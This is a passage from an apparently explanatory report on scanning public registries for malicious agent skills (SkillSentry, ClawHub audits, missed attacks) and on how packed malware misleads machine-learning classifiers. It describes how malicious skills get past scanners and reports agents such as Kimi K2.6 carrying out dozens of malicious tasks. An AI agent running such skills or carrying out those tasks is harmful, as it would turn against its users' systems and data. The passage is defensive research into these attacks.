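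Li and colleagues also tested versions of SkillSentry with parts removed. A version that ran tasks without first reading the source caught 8% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench and 4% in MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks rarely triggered the attack. A version that read the source but ran nothing caught 80% and 84%. When SkillSentry skipped the run without the skill, its average false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 10%. Most of these percentages are based on about 25 malicious and 25 harmless skills per benchmark, so a 4-point difference may be a single skill.

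These tests used only ordinary skills, so they don't prove the paper's central explanation that SkillSentry withstands rewriting because the harmful effect stays the same. The explanation is plausible, but SkillSentry's language model also reads the source closely, and this alone might catch many rewritten skills. Testing sets A to D with the version that doesn't execute skills would show how much observing the effects contributes.

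Truong-Le and colleagues provide some independent evidence that running a skill helps to detect malicious ones. They gave the same language-model system different information about each of 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. With the skill's contents alone, it caught 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. When it also had a record of what happened when an agent tried the skill in a sandbox, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. With pattern alerts instead of the record, it flagged far fewer skills of both kinds, catching 28 and wrongly flagging 3. With both the record and the alerts, it caught 68 and wrongly flagged 5. The sandbox record also includes dangerous commands that the agent declined to run, so the gain doesn't come only from observed effects. They did not test skills designed to evade their system.

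### Cost and blind spots

SkillSentry takes about two minutes per skill, compared with 2 to 8 seconds for scanners without a language model and about 20 seconds for Skill Vetter. It also sends the language model about 188,000 tokens of input per skill, roughly 60 times as many as the better version of Skill Vetter. Scanning a registry of 65,000 skills one at a time would take about 90 days and 12 billion tokens. A registry could run many scans in parallel, or use SkillSentry only for skills that need a closer look, but if a faster scanner chose those skills, SkillSentry would not check the malicious ones that scanner missed.

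An attack also has to happen during the test for SkillSentry to detect it. Because SkillSentry bases its tests on the source, it may never create the conditions that trigger behaviour the source doesn't suggest, such as an attack that depends on a file downloaded months later. If a planned test fails to reach the suspicious behaviour, the system reports the skill as "unresolved" instead of safe, so someone still has to decide whether to install it. An attack that changes only an agent's advice might leave no file change or network request to compare.

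The result of a test may also depend on the agent, so a skill could pass with a cautious agent and then do harm with another. When Zhuang and colleagues gave different models the same 91 malicious tasks and a simple set of tools, Kimi K2.6 carried out 75 attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 17. Inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, Sonnet carried out 33, even though it also blocked more attacks than it had with the simple tools.

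Even in the published results, SkillSentry missed 12 of the 50 malicious skills in set D and flagged 9 of the 50 harmless skills in set B. It flagged none of the 50 harmless skills in set D, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%.

### Malicious skills in public registries

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries. They used pattern matching and a language model that read the instructions to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries have since removed all 157.

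Only 3.7% of the suspicious skills were confirmed, so the patterns are useful for narrowing a search but not for blocking skills automatically. The confirmed attacks were also fairly easy to recognise. Only 15 of the 157 disguised their code. A single publisher had produced 85 of them from one template, and those 85 shared 26 identical lines. A rule that looked for any one of these lines would have caught 54% of the attacks until the publisher changed that line.

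In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) audited ClawHub, the skill registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. ClawHub displays verdicts from a language model, a pattern scanner and VirusTotal. In June 2026, all three had given a verdict on 61,990 skills. At least one had flagged 24,148 of these, but all three had flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38% of the total.

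Disagreement doesn't show which scanner is right, so two annotators examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. They judged whether each skill raised a concern that a person should review, a broader category than skills that are malicious.

| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Other skills that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Patterns | 22% | 5% |
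| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

Xiong and Zhang weighted these figures to represent a pool of 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archive. The pool is not a random sample of ClawHub, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

### Attacks that no scanner flagged

Liu and colleagues ran only skills that a pattern or the language model had flagged as suspicious, so all 157 confirmed attacks had been flagged first. They did not run the other 94,093 skills in containers. The sample therefore can't show how many attacks the first step missed, or whether those attacks were better disguised. The finding that few attackers disguise their code is uncertain for the same reason, since successful disguise could have kept a skill out of the sample. Benchmarks that reuse these skills, including MaliciousSkillBench, have the same bias.

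Liu and colleagues missed some attacks even among the suspicious skills. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 that they had not confirmed as malicious and judged 1.9% to be missed attacks. Across all 4,130, that would be about 80, compared with the 157 they had confirmed. Another 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that had not activated within the 60-second limit. The researchers call their count of 157 a lower bound.

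Xiong and Zhang examined 100 skills that no scanner had flagged and found that, after weighting, 24% needed review. The annotators judged the files without running them and counted any serious concern, so the 24% can't be read as the share that were attacks. If malicious skills were as rare on ClawHub as in Liu and colleagues' sample, about one in 600, 100 skills would probably include none.

Measuring the number of missed attacks would require running a random sample of unflagged skills. If a sample of 3,000 showed no attacks, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. That would still allow for up to 94 attacks among the 94,093 skills that Liu and colleagues never ran. The test would also count only attacks that happened during the observed runs.

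## Packed malware: an older version of the problem

Antivirus researchers were dealing with packing, a conspicuous but unreliable sign of malware, long before anyone scanned agent skills. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps the result in a small new program. When a user starts the new program, it unpacks the original in memory and runs it, so the behaviour stays the same even though the file looks very different. Malware authors use packers to hide their code from scanners. Raff and Nicholas (2020) explain in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that honest developers also use them to make downloads smaller, stop competitors from studying the code or delay pirated copies.

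Compression and encryption both raise a file's entropy. Tools that look for packing have often used a threshold of about 7 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8, but installers, archives and media files can also exceed it. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) examined 200,000 Windows programs and found that 76.2% of the malware and 73.1% of the harmless files were packed, counting installers as packed. On their data, a rule that calls packed files malicious and unpacked files harmless would be right 51.6% of the time. Low entropy doesn't rule out packing either. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (2020) reports that over 30% of 50,000 low-entropy malware samples used some form of packing.

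### Packing the harmless files

A classifier's training data can be quite different from Qaiser and colleagues' collection. If most of the malware in the training data is packed and most of the harmless files are not, anything that packing changes in a file will help predict the label.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, tested whether classifiers had learned this. They trained two classifiers on about two million files. One uses short byte sequences (n-grams), and the other, MalConv, is a neural network that reads the raw bytes. They then used UPX, a popular packer, to pack both the harmless and the malicious files in a test set of about 80,000, and scanned them again without retraining the classifiers. They ran the same test on four commercial antivirus products.

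| Detector | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, packed | Malware flagged, original | Malware flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | 7.9% | 25.2% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 31.9% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Antivirus 1 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 99.5% | 60.8% |
| Antivirus 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Antivirus 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 80.5% | 57.6% |
| Antivirus 4 | 6.2% | 6.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

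False alarms more than tripled for both classifiers, while three of the four antivirus products missed more malware instead. Those products probably relied on signatures, which match particular byte patterns that packing hides. The fourth seems to unpack UPX files before scanning them. Fleshman and colleagues attribute the classifiers' false alarms to training data in which most packed files were malware. However, both classifiers still passed at least two thirds of the packed harmless files, so they were not simply flagging every packed file as malicious.

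### Varying the share of packed harmless files

Researchers have to change the training data to show that it causes the false alarms. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) did this with 50,724 Windows programs: 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones. The researchers also packed these programs themselves with nine widely used packers, so that they knew which packer had produced each file. Their main classifier was a Random Forest that used more than 56,000 features, including header fields, the entropy of each section, byte sequences and readable text, all measured without running the program.

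They first trained the classifier on unpacked harmless files and packed malware. It flagged 2.6% of new unpacked harmless files but 23.4% of packed ones. In a version of the experiment using the nine known packers, it flagged 99.8% of the packed harmless files.

The researchers then raised the packed share of the harmless training files from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, keeping the training set the same size. With the nine packers, the false alarm rate on packed harmless files fell from 99.8% to 16.0%. With files packed by their original developers, the rate on packed files also fell, but the rate on unpacked files rose from 3.2% to 16.2% because the training set contained fewer of them.

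Packing equal shares of the harmless files and the malware is not enough if the two groups use different packers. In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues packed the harmless training files with four of the packers and the malware with the other five, then swapped the packers in the test. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on how they divided the packers. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier had learned to label files by their packer.

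Commercial products also did badly. In February 2019, the researchers submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files per packer to VirusTotal and examined the results from six machine-learning engines that classify files without running them. The engines flagged 67% to 92% of the harmless files as malicious. For every engine and packer, the detection rate was within two points of the false-alarm rate, so the engines could not distinguish packed malware from packed harmless programs. The UPX result is surprising because Fleshman and colleagues' classifiers could still tell the two apart after UPX packing. The engines' error rates on UPX files were also close to those on fully encrypted files, although UPX leaves much more of the original file readable. An independent repetition would be useful.

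### What remains readable after packing

Aghakhani and colleagues showed that, for common packers, a classifier can learn to tell packed malware from packed harmless files. Many researchers had assumed that it could learn nothing from a packed file except that it was packed. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested on files from a single packer, so that packing could not reveal the label, the classifier flagged 4% to 10% of the harmless files and missed 3% to 9% of the malware.

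It could do this because packers leave parts of a file unchanged. Many keep the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program, and the packer UPX keeps one imported function from each library the program uses. Most also keep the headers of compressed archives inside the file, and these headers were more common in the harmless programs. These remnants helped predict whether a program was labelled malicious, but they reflect how developers built and packaged it more than what it does.

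The classifier could therefore raise false alarms or miss malware when an unfamiliar packer left different remnants. Aghakhani and colleagues trained it on eight packers and tested it on the ninth. The false-alarm rate was between 5% and 17% for six of the nine packers, but it was 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy, which strips out the version information that the classifier relied on. The classifier missed less than 5% of the malware in each of these tests. But when they trained it on all nine packers and tested it on the packed files as originally collected, it missed about 42% of the malware.

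The researchers also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. A classifier retrained on its output was still 72.7% accurate, because the harmless programs in the collection were larger on average and encryption did not hide the difference. In the agent traces, length similarly replaced entropy as a cue. After they removed file size and file entropy and reselected the other features on balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%.

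### From compiler traces to certificates

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used the same collection to test which features a classifier relies on as packing becomes less informative. They built six training mixes of 8,792 files. Half of each mix was packed malware, and the packed share of the harmless half rose from 0% to 100% across the six mixes. For each mix, they trained TabNet, a neural network, five times on samples chosen to overlap as little as possible, and kept only models with accuracy above 90%.

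A neural network's decisions are hard to read directly, so Mohammed and Zhang used TRUSTEE, which builds a decision tree that imitates the network. TRUSTEE repeatedly samples the data, records the network's classifications and fits trees to those instead of to the true labels. It then selects a tree that closely matches the network's classifications. The tree shows which features are enough to imitate the network and how much each contributes. The researchers looked up the leading features in the program files to find out what they were.

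| Packed share of harmless files | Accuracy of calling every packed file malicious (calculated) | Leading feature in the trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | a string left by the compiler (4 of 5 runs) |
| 20% | 90% | certificate bytes |
| 40% | 80% | certificate bytes (5 of 5 runs) |
| 60% | 70% | certificate bytes |
| 80% | 60% | certificate bytes (4 of 5 runs) |
| 100% | 50% | certificate bytes and text strings |

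In the first mix, the leading feature was the string "QQSV", which looks like text but is four machine instructions that a common compiler produces. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked harmless files but in only about 340 to 370 of the packed malicious ones, because packing hides the instructions. The entropy of the files' sections also ranked among the top three features in two of the five runs. The network was therefore using signs of whether a file was packed.

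Once a fifth of the harmless files were packed, byte sequences from digital certificates became the dominant features. Developers use these certificates to sign their programs, and the signature usually survives in packed harmless files, while most of the malware had none. When every file was packed, certificates were still dominant, along with fragments of text such as version information. Across all the mixes, Mohammed and Zhang classified 85% to 90% of the important features as artifacts unrelated to malicious behaviour.

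By their counts, the certificates were a close substitute for "QQSV". In the first mix, a rule that called every file without "QQSV" malicious would be right for about 80% of files. The same kind of rule based on one certificate sequence would be right for about 79%, because that sequence occurred in 61% of the unpacked harmless files and 4% of the malware. In the mix with 40% packed harmless files, the certificate rule would be right for about 80%. Balancing the packing only removed the slightly better cue and left the certificate cue, which had been available all along.

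Balancing one cue can therefore make a classifier switch to another without getting any better at recognising harm. If researchers also balanced the certificates, the classifier might well rely on text strings instead, since these already ranked second in several runs. Balancing is still worthwhile, because it cut false alarms from 99.8% to 16.0% in the earlier study, but a classifier that does well on balanced data may be relying on other shortcuts.

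A certificate can show who published a program, which is relevant to whether a user should trust it. But a short byte sequence doesn't show that a signature is valid, and Aghakhani and colleagues point out that even malware such as Stuxnet has carried valid signatures.

The experiment is also limited because none of the mixes contains unpacked malware. Every unpacked file in the first five is therefore harmless, and only the last mix makes packing completely uninformative. The trees are also indirect evidence, because when several features carry the same information, a tree may match the network's predictions closely while using different features. Retraining TabNet without the certificate features, or testing the trained network on the same programs with their signatures removed, would show more directly how much it depends on those features.

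Mohammed and Zhang report the same pattern for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. But the five importance values they published for XGBoost on the first mix match TabNet's to three decimal places. This may be a copying error, so the XGBoost result deserves little weight until someone checks the values.

### A study that found little effect

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, found more reassuringly that packing had almost no relationship with detection. They collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 malware families, and 16,611 harmless ones. They trained a Random Forest on much the same kinds of features as Aghakhani and colleagues and compared its detection rate for each family with the share of that family's files that were packed. If packing made malware harder to recognise, heavily packed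 families should have had lower detection rates, but the correlation was only 0.015.

One difference is the training data. In their 2023 study, Dambra and colleagues identified known packers or similar protection tools in only 22% of their malware, whereas all the malware in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments was packed. A classifier that had learned only that packed means malicious would have missed most of the malware in the 2023 study, so classifiers trained on that data had to learn other features. The 22% is a lower bound, because packer-detection tools can't recognise every custom packer. It also excludes installers, which Qaiser and colleagues counted as packed.

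The known packers also appeared in both the training and the test files. Aghakhani and colleagues had found low error rates under that condition too, and the 2023 study supports their explanation. On packed files, the classifier relied more on raw byte sequences, which made up 62% of feature importance, compared with 49% on unpacked files. The share for instruction sequences, which packing hides, fell from 23% on unpacked files to 8% on packed ones.

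The most important difference is what the studies measured. The correlation concerns missed malware, but a classifier that treats packing as a sign of malice mainly makes mistakes on harmless files. Fleshman and colleagues' two classifiers caught almost as much malware after packing as before, so they too would have seemed nearly unaffected if nobody had packed the harmless files. A bias towards flagging packed files might have raised detection rates for heavily packed families in the 2023 study, and there was no sign of that. This is a weak test, though, because the classifier already detected about 96% of the malware, which left little room for packing to help. A direct test would measure how often the classifier flags packed harmless programs.
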